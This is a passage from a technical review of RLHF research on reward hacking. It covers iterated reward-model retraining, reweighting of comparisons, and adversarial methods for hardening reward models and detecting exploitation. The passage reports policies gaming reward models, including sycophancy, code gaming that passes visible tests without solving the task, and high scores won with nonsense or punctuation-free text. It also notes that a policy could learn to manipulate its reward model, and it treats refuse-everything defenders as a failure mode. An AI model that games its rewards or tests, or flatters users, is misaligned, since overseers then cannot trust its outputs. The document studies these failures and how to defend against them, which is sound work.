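Gauthier and colleagues treat iterated RLHF as a leader–follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The policy leads by producing text, and the reward model follows by fitting the labels on that text. Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward model's weights after retraining on the policy's output. If $J$ is the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty, its full gradient has two parts:

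$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{ordinary}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{parameter steering}}$$

The ordinary part measures how a change in the policy affects its score under the current reward model. The parameter-steering part measures how the same change affects the score by altering the next reward model. PPO computes only the ordinary part because it treats the reward model as fixed.

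Suppose the reward model overrates a kind of reply by 3 points. The ordinary gradient treats all 3 points as a gain. But if the policy writes many such replies, people will label them and the retrained reward model will score them lower. Including the steering part subtracts this future drop in score, so training pushes the policy less toward exploiting the error.

The remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing part to each reply's reward. If $r$ is the reward model's score, $U$ is the true value and the reward model learns by squared error, the corrected reward is

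$$r - \gamma\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the squared gradient measures how easily training on this reply would change its score. The correction lowers the reward for overrated replies and raises it for underrated ones.

The approximation saves computation, and it also always penalises overrating because it includes only a reply's effect on its own score. The exact correction depends on how the reply would change the scores of the policy's replies in general, so it can be positive for a reply that raises those scores. A policy trained with the exact correction might therefore learn to manipulate the reward model.

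### How an error could survive retraining

It isn't obvious why retraining would reinforce an error, because if the policy exploits a fault and people label the results honestly, their labels contradict the fault. In their appendix, Gauthier and colleagues instead describe a policy that is already exploiting a new error by the time the reward model corrects the old one. An error can still persist if the reward model is too simple to represent the truth, if it forgets earlier corrections, or if the policy's output is too uniform to reveal what is wrong.

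Their simplest experiment combines all three. The policy chooses 50 numbers, and true utility peaks at 10 when the first three are 2 and the others are 0. The reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so its score rises without limit in one direction. In each of 300 rounds, the policy took one training step, and then the reward model learned from the latest action alone. Under standard training, the policy kept increasing the 47 numbers that should be 0, and true utility fell. With the correction, the policy came close to the ideal.

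A proof for an idealised version shows why further rounds don't help. If the policy jumps to its best response each time, every action lies in the same direction as the reward model's starting weights, so retraining changes the length of the weight vector but never its direction.

Retraining can go wrong even if the direction is exactly right. With the toy experiment's settings, the ideal action is about 3.5 units from zero, but the process settles at about 5.0 if the learning rate is small enough. True utility there is about 5 out of 10. The reward model also predicts about 5, so it is correct about the only action it is retrained on, and there is no error for retraining to correct.

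Wolf and colleagues describe the same kind of resting point in their appendix. They call a reward model *performatively stable* if retraining it on its own policy's output would leave it unchanged. Stability guarantees that the reward model is accurate on the text the policy writes, but not on other text, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy has found the best text. A narrow gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore a good sign about the reward model, but it isn't enough to show that the policy is the best one.

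Iterated RLHF is also not certain to reach a stable point. The standard guarantee requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's output, and PPO can violate this condition. If two replies start out equally likely and the reward model scores one 0.1 points higher, the optimal policy under Ma and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.04 gives that reply 92% of the probability. If retraining reverses the lead, the reply's share falls to 8%, so a 0.2-point correction to the gap replaces most of the data for the next round.

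### Tests on a small network and Llama-3.2-1B

Gauthier and colleagues next used a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units as the reward model. The policy chose ten numbers. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps and the reward model trained on the latest 50 samples, five of which were new. Standard training approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. The results held across five seeds.

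In both of these experiments, the correction used the true utility $U$. If $k$ stands for $\gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$, the corrected reward is the same as

$$(1-k)\,r + k\,U$$

so the remedy mixes the right answer into the reward. In the linear experiment, $k$ is 1.2 at the ideal action, where the true utility has a weight of 1.2 and the reward model's score a weight of −0.2. It isn't surprising that this policy found the ideal. The experiments show that standard training can fail, but they say little about how well the remedy would work when nobody knows the true utility.

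The test on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, included a version that estimates the reward model's error from the reward model's latest update, so it doesn't need the true utility during policy training. If the update reduced a reply's lead over a reference reply, the reward model had probably been overrating that reply. The estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

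Training lasted 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight short replies. The program selected one by its reward, with or without a correction, and trained the policy to imitate it. A frozen copy of the original Llama model then compared the selected reply with one of its own, and the reward model learned from the result. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger language model, judged the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA.

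| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated correction against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The advantage of the estimated correction is small. Counting each tie as half a win reduces its win rate to 52.5%. The reported one-sided p-value of 0.029 would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each method also had only one training run, so these figures don't account for variation between seeds.

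The "true preferences" in this experiment also call for caution, because the frozen model rated each reply by the probability it assigned to the text. The best reply was therefore the one most typical of the original model, and a correction towards that standard works much like a stronger KL penalty. The published comparisons leave out the untrained model, which might have done as well as the corrected policies.

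Refusals may also have helped the policy with the stronger correction. The judge was instructed to punish false statements, and this policy declined to answer in four of the ten printed examples. In two of those four, the policy from standard training answered correctly.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during the small-network experiment and found it false at every one. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full-curvature version, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports the approximation, but both versions rely on the same theory of how retraining changes the reward model.

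### Where the two studies differ

The designs have little in common beyond repeated retraining:

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |
| New data per round | 1,000 comparisons | 5 samples | 1 comparison |
| Data for retraining | Latest, sampled or pooled | Latest 50 in the main test | Latest 4 comparisons per update |
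| Policy at the start of a round | Original, continued or in between | Continued | Continued |
| Reward model at the start of a round | Original checkpoint | Continued | Continued, final layer only |

The two studies' results mostly agree where their designs overlap. The worst version Wolf and colleagues tested combined a continued policy with a fixed amount of comparison data, and it is also the version closest to standard training in the study by Gauthier and colleagues. In further tests with the small network, Gauthier and colleagues found that keeping the full history of samples brought standard training close to the best action without any correction.

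Storing more past samples helped only when the full history was kept. Increasing the number of stored samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent the failure. At five new samples per round, 500 samples cover only the last 100 of 4,000 rounds, while the full history reaches 20,000 samples. The full history also includes the early rounds, when the policy was still exploring, so the reward model still trains on samples from regions the policy no longer visits.

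The studies seem to conflict over whether a policy can recover without restarting. The small-network policy did so with a full history, but the continued language model did not recover. Wolf and colleagues report the continued policy with sampled rather than pooled data, so pooling might have helped. The policies also explored differently. In the small-network experiment, the researchers set the amount of random variation by a schedule, so training could not reduce it, whereas a language model can become so repetitive that it stops producing the alternatives a better reward model would favour.

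The size of the reward model mattered in both studies. In the small-network tests, widening the layers from 32 units to 256 largely eliminated the failure. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that collapse is particularly likely when the reward model lacks the capacity to represent true utility.

Too little capacity is a different fault from overfitting. A reward model that is too small makes errors even on its training data, and more data of the same kind won't remove them. Enlarging it helps, but enlarging an overfitted model can make it overfit more. The larger network had about 69,000 weights and the smaller about 1,400, and both trained on 50 samples at a time. If overfitting had caused the collapse, the larger network should have done worse. The smaller network nearly succeeded with the full history, so its capacity wasn't a fixed limit.

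A lack of capacity doesn't seem to explain Ma and colleagues' result. Both of their toxicity models had 3 billion parameters, and training was more stable with the one trained on ten times as much data. The failure that Gauthier and colleagues demonstrate is therefore a warning about retraining, but it doesn't explain the difference between Ma and colleagues' two runs. More varied comparisons, kept from round to round, would be a better repair for an overfitted toxicity model than a larger network.

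### Reweighting comparisons instead of collecting new ones

New human comparisons are expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose retraining the reward model on the old ones with different weights. If $\pi_1$ is the original policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, a comparison between replies $a$ and $b$ gets the weight

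$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a)\,\pi_i(b)}{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_1(b)}$$

A comparison gets more weight if the current policy has become more likely to write both replies. If each reply is ten times as likely as before, the weight is 100.

Their argument starts from a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly and has to be more accurate on some replies than on others. Standard training makes it as accurate as possible on the original policy's replies, and even unlimited data from that policy would not make it as accurate as possible on the current policy's replies. Reweighting shifts its accuracy towards the current policy's replies. In summarisation and chatbot tests, the method outperformed standard PPO, direct preference optimisation and two related methods. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the current policy's replies during PPO,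 and reports faster training and better results on a separate evaluation set.

However, reweighting could make an overfitted reward model worse, because a few comparisons can dominate the training. If 99 comparisons have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the 100 comparisons are worth only about four equally weighted ones. This estimate uses a standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Taking the square root of each weight, a compromise of the kind Ackermann and colleagues describe, raises the estimate to about 60 but corrects less of the shift. Their error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the method is safest while the policy is still close to its start.

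### Two policies that both change the data

None of these studies trained a red team model against a blue team model. In such adversarial training, the red team model changes the prompts while the blue team model changes the replies, so both the prompts and the replies in a toxicity model's training data can go out of date.

A learned attacker complicates reweighting in particular, because it changes how likely each prompt is. The formula above omits the prompt's probability, which is valid only if that probability is the same before and after training. With a learned attacker, each weight would also need to include the ratio of the prompt's new probability to its old one, and the old probability is unknown for prompts from a dataset such as Safe-RLHF.

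Pooling old and new labels seems likely to help here too, since an attacker can return to an old trick. Suppose people label harmless political headlines correctly, the toxicity model stops scoring them too high, and the attacker moves on to another topic. If the next retraining uses only the latest dialogues, the toxicity model may start overrating headlines again, and the attacker can go back to them. Keeping the old labels makes this less likely.

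Ma and colleagues' training loop, GRTS, already runs dialogues between every attacker and every defender, so researchers could have several defenders answer the same attack and ask people to compare the replies. Replies from different defenders would usually vary more than replies from one defender that refuses everything, so the comparisons would be more informative. People should also label each reply as safe or harmful, to catch errors that raise the scores of all replies to one attack.

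New labels have to make up enough of the training data to affect the reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, each round contributed a quarter of the final pool. If 1,000 comparisons were added to a toxicity model's original 30,000, the new ones would be only 3% of the data, and after four such rounds they would be 12%. Researchers might need to give recent comparisons extra weight, which risks overfitting to them.

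GRTS also restarts each new attacker from the same fine-tuned model, much like the most reliable option in iterated RLHF. But its populations preserve policies trained under earlier toxicity models. Each retraining would put the old entries in the payoff matrix on a different scale from the new ones, so the program would have to rescore all the saved dialogues before computing the mixtures. The proof that GRTS approaches an equilibrium would also no longer apply directly, because it assumes fixed payoffs.

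Parameter steering extends to two players more neatly. Applying the same approximation to each side's reward gives

$$\text{red: } r - k(r-U), \qquad \text{blue: } -r + k(r-U)$$

where $r$ is the toxicity score and $U$ is now the true harm. The attacker earns less for a false success, and the defender earns less for harm that the toxicity model misses. The two rewards still add up to zero, so the correction would not upset the structure of the game.

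In practice $U$ is unknown, and estimating it from the toxicity model's latest update could fail when that model overfits, because its scores would then change partly through memorising individual new labels. The correction would count those changes as earlier errors and pass the noise on to both policies.

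## Whether training reward models on adversarial examples prevents the failure

Adversarial training tries to find a reward model's errors before a policy exploits them. Researchers search for replies that the reward model scores too highly, add them to its training data as bad replies, and retrain it. Ordinary retraining corrects errors only after a policy has exploited them and people have labelled the results. If adversarial training works, a policy trained on the new scores should improve for longer before its true quality starts to fall.

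### Using a second reward model to find errors

A high score alone doesn't show whether a reply is good or overrated, and having people judge every reply would be expensive. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement with a second reward model as the sign of an error. Its method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking language model to write replies that the target reward model scores well and the second one scores badly.

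Let $r_1$ be the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's score, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $r_1$ is above the starting model's average for the prompt, the attacker's reward is

$$r_1 - \lambda r_2$$

with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. Other replies are meant to earn less than any reply above the threshold.

The large $\lambda$ matters because two reward models can disagree about how good a good reply is. Suppose one reply scores 5 and 2, and another scores 1 and −2. Both gaps are 3 points, but only the second reply is likely to be bad. With $\lambda$ at 10, the attacker's reward is −15 for the first reply and 21 for the second. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two scores equal weight, the attacker's success rate fell from 93% to 16%, and when they removed the threshold, it fell to zero.

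Disagreement was informative only when it was large. Its correlation with gold reward was only −0.05 among the starting model's own replies, but −0.70 among the attacker's. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding adversarial examples, but that penalising it throughout policy training would mostly add noise.

The first test of the search used a simulated standard of quality. A 70-billion-parameter gold model relabelled a set of comparisons, and two 8-billion-parameter reward models were trained on those labels in different orders. A reply counted as a strict success if the target reward model scored it above average but the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on 93% of training prompts and all test prompts, with four attempts per prompt. A policy trained on the target's score for three times the best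 number of steps succeeded on less than 3%, because most of its replies were still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

They then attacked three leading public reward models. An attack succeeded if the target model ranked the attacker's reply above another reply and the judge ranked the two in the opposite order.

| Target reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
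| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper's introduction gives success rates above 80%, which is slightly too high for the largest model, since human judges put its rate at 78.85%. The judges saw only 50 examples per method, so the difference is within the margin of error. One reward model gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, another to long replies with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Their size evidently didn't keep these models from giving high scores to text that any reader would reject.

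### How much longer policy training stayed sound

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues kept only the attacks with unusually large disagreement. They paired each with an ordinary reply from the starting model, labelled the ordinary reply as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

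In tests on real preference data, policies trained with a reward model that had been trained on adversarial examples stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF, though the paper's introduction gives only the upper figure. In the simulated test, with three random seeds, the best gold reward improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that it fell less afterwards. Fu and colleagues got much the same benefit from bounding rewards in their tests. The adversarial method took about 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

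Performance was best with about 1,000 adversarial examples and fell with more. Bukharin and colleagues tentatively attribute the decline to overfitting, because the attacks were not very diverse. If so, mode collapse in the attacker can cause overfitting in the reward model, because an attacker that has found one successful pattern keeps producing similar examples, and the reward model fits that pattern at the expense of everything else. Bukharin and colleagues did not measure the diversity of the attacks or of the final policies' output.

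Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, generate their examples by altering existing text, which needs no attacking language model. They treat reward models and the models that rank search results as one family, since both give texts a score. During training, the program makes a small edit to a reply or inserts an unrelated sentence, and adds a penalty if the altered version scores higher than the original:

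$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(\text{altered}) - r(\text{original})\big)^2$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. The combined method also disturbs the numerical representation of the words directly.

Tamber and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter reward model by searching for edits that would make a rejected reply outscore the preferred one. The table shows how often this succeeded within 512 steps. The last row instead shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised a good reply's score.

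| Alteration | Ordinary reward model | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word changes guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word changes proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The searches were long, and the number of steps they needed rose from about 49 to 83 in the third row. Nearly every search of that kind still succeeded.

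Tamber and colleagues then trained policies with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, normalising the rewards to put the reward models on comparable scales. Policies trained on the adversarially trained reward models tended to have a lower KL divergence per token from the starting model, and those trained with the strongest adversarial training drifted least. The 8-billion-parameter policies trained this way also did better in comparisons judged by a language model. Excluding ties, the policy whose reward model had medium-strength adversarial training won 52% of comparisons against the policy from ordinary RLHF at one KL weight and 54% at another.

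These gains are small, and ordinary RLHF hadn't failed in this experiment, since its policies also clearly beat the untrained model. The result therefore shows that adversarial training modestly improved RLHF that was already working, but doesn't show that it prevents collapse. The stronger adversarial training gave no significant further gain in preference over the medium strength.

The strongest hardened reward model had a higher loss on ordinary held-out comparisons than the unhardened one, yet it trained a better policy. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation. This evidently doesn't hold for reward models trained on adversarial examples, so held-out loss alone would be a poor way to choose between hardened toxicity models.

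The main results of Tamber and colleagues include no measure of output diversity. Lower drift does not show that outputs stayed diverse, because a defender can learn to refuse everything with very little drift.

### Reward models that score their own favourites lower

A pessimistic reward model gives a low score to any reply whose quality the data don't establish. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train one by making it compete with its own choices. For each prompt, a fixed language model writes 64 replies and the reward model picks its favourite. Training then adjusts the reward model to minimise

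$$\big(\text{average score of favourites} - \text{average score of reference replies}\big) + \beta \times \text{loss on human comparisons}$$

where $\beta$ here is the weight on fitting the data, not the KL weight. If the comparisons show that replies like the favourite really are better, lowering its score raises the second term. If nothing in the data supports the high score, little prevents it from falling.

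This also counteracts the score inflation that overfitting can cause. Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, using 1-billion-parameter models. A language model judge compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
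| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic reward model prevented a severe failure. With the penalty, the ordinary reward model did better than the pessimistic one, and its result of 40.2% was nearly as good as the best pessimistic result. Xu and colleagues suggest that combining the penalty with pessimism excludes good policies. But with the penalty, the pessimistic run moved slightly further from its starting policy than the ordinary run did, although the added restraint would be expected to keep it closer.

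When there is no KL penalty to weigh against the reward, dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which policy is best. The improvement from 7.2% to 40.8% in the runs without the penalty therefore probably came from changes in which replies scored highest rather than from a change in scale, although scale can still affect how PPO updates the policy during training.

Xu and colleagues prove that the policy a pessimistic reward model ranks highest is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and it is of little use if the data cover no good policy.

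The main results don't include a measure of diversity, and the design does little to prevent mode collapse. A KL divergence of 114 is roughly enough for a policy to give the single 50-token reply in the earlier example every time. In a second test, the policy continued film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment. Without a KL penalty, it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with one. The higher score is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the reviews were, because the model that ended every story with a wedding party had also become very good at producing positive sentiment.

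### Discounting suspicious replies

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and uses a second system to detect when its scores are unreliable. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network called the auditor, which reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a reply is genuinely good. A language model called the hacker learns to raise the reward model's score without lowering $A$, while the auditor learns to recognise the hacker's replies.

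The trained auditor then stays fixed while a new policy trains on the discounted reward

$$r \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. On average the auditor gave genuine replies a probability of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a score of 10 becomes about 7.9 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

Beigi and colleagues compared this method with several others, using three random seeds. The table shows two of their tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

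| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| PPO with the ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's replies | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adversarial retraining reduced the problem in both tests but left much of it in place. Retraining on the hacker's replies removed about 73% of the sycophancy that PPO had added, but only 46% of the code gaming. The auditor removed 93% of the sycophancy and 73% of the code gaming. Helpfulness was 78.6 with the auditor, close to the 79.2 of ordinary PPO, but fell to 72.8 with Adv-RM.

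The figures for Adv-RM are a useful test because they come from other researchers, though ones promoting a rival method. Beigi and colleagues argue that disagreement between the two reward models misses these faults because both learn the same biases from the same data. Their explanation of the auditor's advantage is less convincing. They call retraining a one-time fix and the auditor continuous, but the retrained reward model and the auditor are both fixed before policy training begins, and both affect the score of every reply. The advantage more plausibly comes from the auditor's access to the reward model's internal activations. Among high-scoring replies, these activations separated genuine from exploitative ones well, while the final score hardly separated them.

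A toxicity model would need a different discount because its scores can be negative. Multiplying a score of −5 by a small number brings it closer to zero, so a failed attack would become nearly neutral for the attacker whenever the auditor was suspicious. Shifting the scores to be positive would avoid this, but the discount would then depend on where researchers put the zero point.

Miao and colleagues detect replies that exploit the reward model, without training a hacker. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each reply into a short numerical code and predicts preferences from the code alone. A penalty on the amount of information in the code, called an information bottleneck, discourages the model from keeping details that don't help the prediction. This should make it less likely to memorise incidental features of its training comparisons, so InfoRM is one of the more direct treatments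 for overfitting.

In tests with four language models, replies that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model had codes far from those of the starting model's replies. Miao and colleagues measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the codes normally vary in each direction. If the codes of ordinary replies have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 5 in another, and the two are uncorrelated, a code 5 units from the mean is an outlier in the first direction but typical in the second. Researchers can subtract this distance from the reward, or track the share of replies with improbably large distances during training as a warning of exploitation.

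InfoRM did well against an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty. With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy on 58.5% of helpfulness prompts and the policy trained with the ordinary reward model on 13.9%. On safety, InfoRM did much worse against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. With Qwen2.5-7B, it won 29.7% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost 37.8%. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM raised its wins to 33.9% and reduced its losses to 27.1%.

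These comparisons measure quality, not diversity. Outlier detection can miss mode collapse completely, because a policy that repeats one typical reply produces no outliers. If the starting model often refuses dangerous requests, a defender that refuses everything may look normal by this measure. The distance penalty could also encourage repetition, since it is larger for unusual replies, including good ones.

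### Repairing the reward model and the policy together

Hardening a reward model doesn't repair a policy that already gives harmful replies, and a policy trained on a faulty reward model may learn the fault again. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore repairs the reward model first, then the policy. Its attacker is a language model that builds each attack from a topic, an invented identity, a goal and a way of framing the request. It also writes one harmful and one safe reply to each attack.

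The attack tests the two models separately. The policy fails if it gives a harmful reply, and the reward model fails if it scores harmful text too highly. Cases in which both fail are the most serious, because the reward then reinforces the harm. Liang and colleagues retrain the reward model on the cases in which it failed, mixed with general data and harmless requests that should be answered. They then train the policy with the retrained reward model.

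ARES tests its repair method on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. Training on 4,000 ARES examples raised the share of safe replies on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 75% to 95%. Training on a general safety dataset of 10,800 comparisons reached 88%. When the search for weaknesses was repeated on the repaired system, the share of attempts that found one fell from 63.5% to 4.3%.

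Repairing the reward model appears to account for a good part of this. The policy's safety on HarmBench reached 91% with the full repair and 2,000 attacks, but only 86% with the original reward model and 3,000 attacks.

ARES also shows that a defender's safety score can rise as it moves towards refusing everything. When the examples of harmless requests were left out, safety on another benchmark rose from 97% to 99%, but wrongful refusals nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%. The main results measure wrongful refusals but not output diversity, so they would not reveal a defender that keeps giving the same answer in the same words.

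### Errors that the search doesn't find

Each of these methods repairs the errors that its search finds. After two rounds, Adv-RM's attack stopped working on the repaired reward model, but the same kind of attack had supplied the training examples. Similarly, the 4.3% figure for ARES covers weaknesses that ARES can find. Liang and colleagues note that ARES covers single requests in text, may miss rare or long ones, and isn't designed to defend against optimised strings of characters.

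Training against one kind of attack also protects unevenly against others. Tamber and colleagues found that training search models against word changes often gave little protection against inserted text, and vice versa. Their reward models trained against inserted sentences, however, also became somewhat harder to fool with word changes. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected padded answers fairly well but did little better than chance at detecting code gaming.

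Tamber and colleagues tested hardened reward models and found that none of their hardening methods gave complete protection against any attack. In 2026, Kwon and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers still gave gibberish higher scores than readable attacks that the defender had refused. Those classifiers had no adversarial training, so this result doesn't show that hardening fails.

Disagreement between reward models doesn't reveal errors that the models share. Two toxicity models trained on different samples of 30,000 entries would memorise different quirks, so their scores should differ on many of the errors that overfitting causes. But both would score a refusal as the safest reply to everything, because both learned the same narrow standard. Adv-RM is therefore better suited to the fault in Ma and colleagues' smaller toxicity model than to the refusals that probably occurred in both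 of their runs.

In adversarial RLHF, the search would also have to find both harmless replies that score too high, which can raise the red team model's reward, and harmful replies that score too low, which can raise the blue team model's reward. Adv-RM can label its examples without human help because a strange reply is usually worse than an ordinary one, but a strange reply isn't necessarily more or less harmful. ARES partly solves this by having its attacker write a deliberately harmful reply, which supplies the label for harmful replies that score too low. People or an independent classifier would still have to label harmless text that scores too high, like the headlines about Donald Trump.

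### Instability in the repair

Training a reward model against an attacker is a form of adversarial training and carries the same risk of instability. Xu and colleagues name this as the main difficulty, because the policy has to learn from a reward model that keeps changing and training may not converge. They therefore keep the policy fixed while repairing the reward model, and use the reward model to choose among the policy's replies.

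Beigi and colleagues train both the hacker and the auditor, which requires three precautions. The auditor updates only when the hacker is deceiving it, it keeps training on a store of old attacks, and the hacker trains against a slowly moving average of the auditor. When they reduced the store from 1,000 replies to 250, code gaming in the final policy rose from 18.4% to 25.0%. Leaving out an initial period of regular updates raised it to 25.5%. Neither change caused a collapse, but each lost a good part of the benefit.

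None of the methods changes the reward model while the final policy is learning from it. This is a sensible way to limit instability, but a toxicity model hardened before adversarial training would be exposed to many iterations of new attackers. One round of hardening may not protect it for that long, and further rounds would change the scores that the earlier models' payoffs depend on.

### Better scores and mode collapse

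Training the reward model on adversarial examples could reduce mode collapse if the model's errors cause the collapse. In the earlier example with 100 equally good replies, overrating one of them by 0.3 points raised its share from 1% to 95% with a KL weight of 0.04. If the training reduced the error to 0.05 points, the reply's share would be about 3%, and nearly all the variety would return.

That calculation assumes that the search finds such an error. Adv-RM searches for replies that are much worse than their scores suggest, but this reply is as good as the others. A second reward model would not score it much lower, so it would never enter the training data. Errors too small to reduce quality can still remove most of the variety, and none of these methods is designed to find them.

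Reducing overoptimisation could even make outputs more repetitive, because a policy that keeps improving for two to three times as many steps has more time to lose diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues saw policies settle on one of two equally good answers when the reward contained no error, so even a perfectly robust reward model would not remove that pressure.
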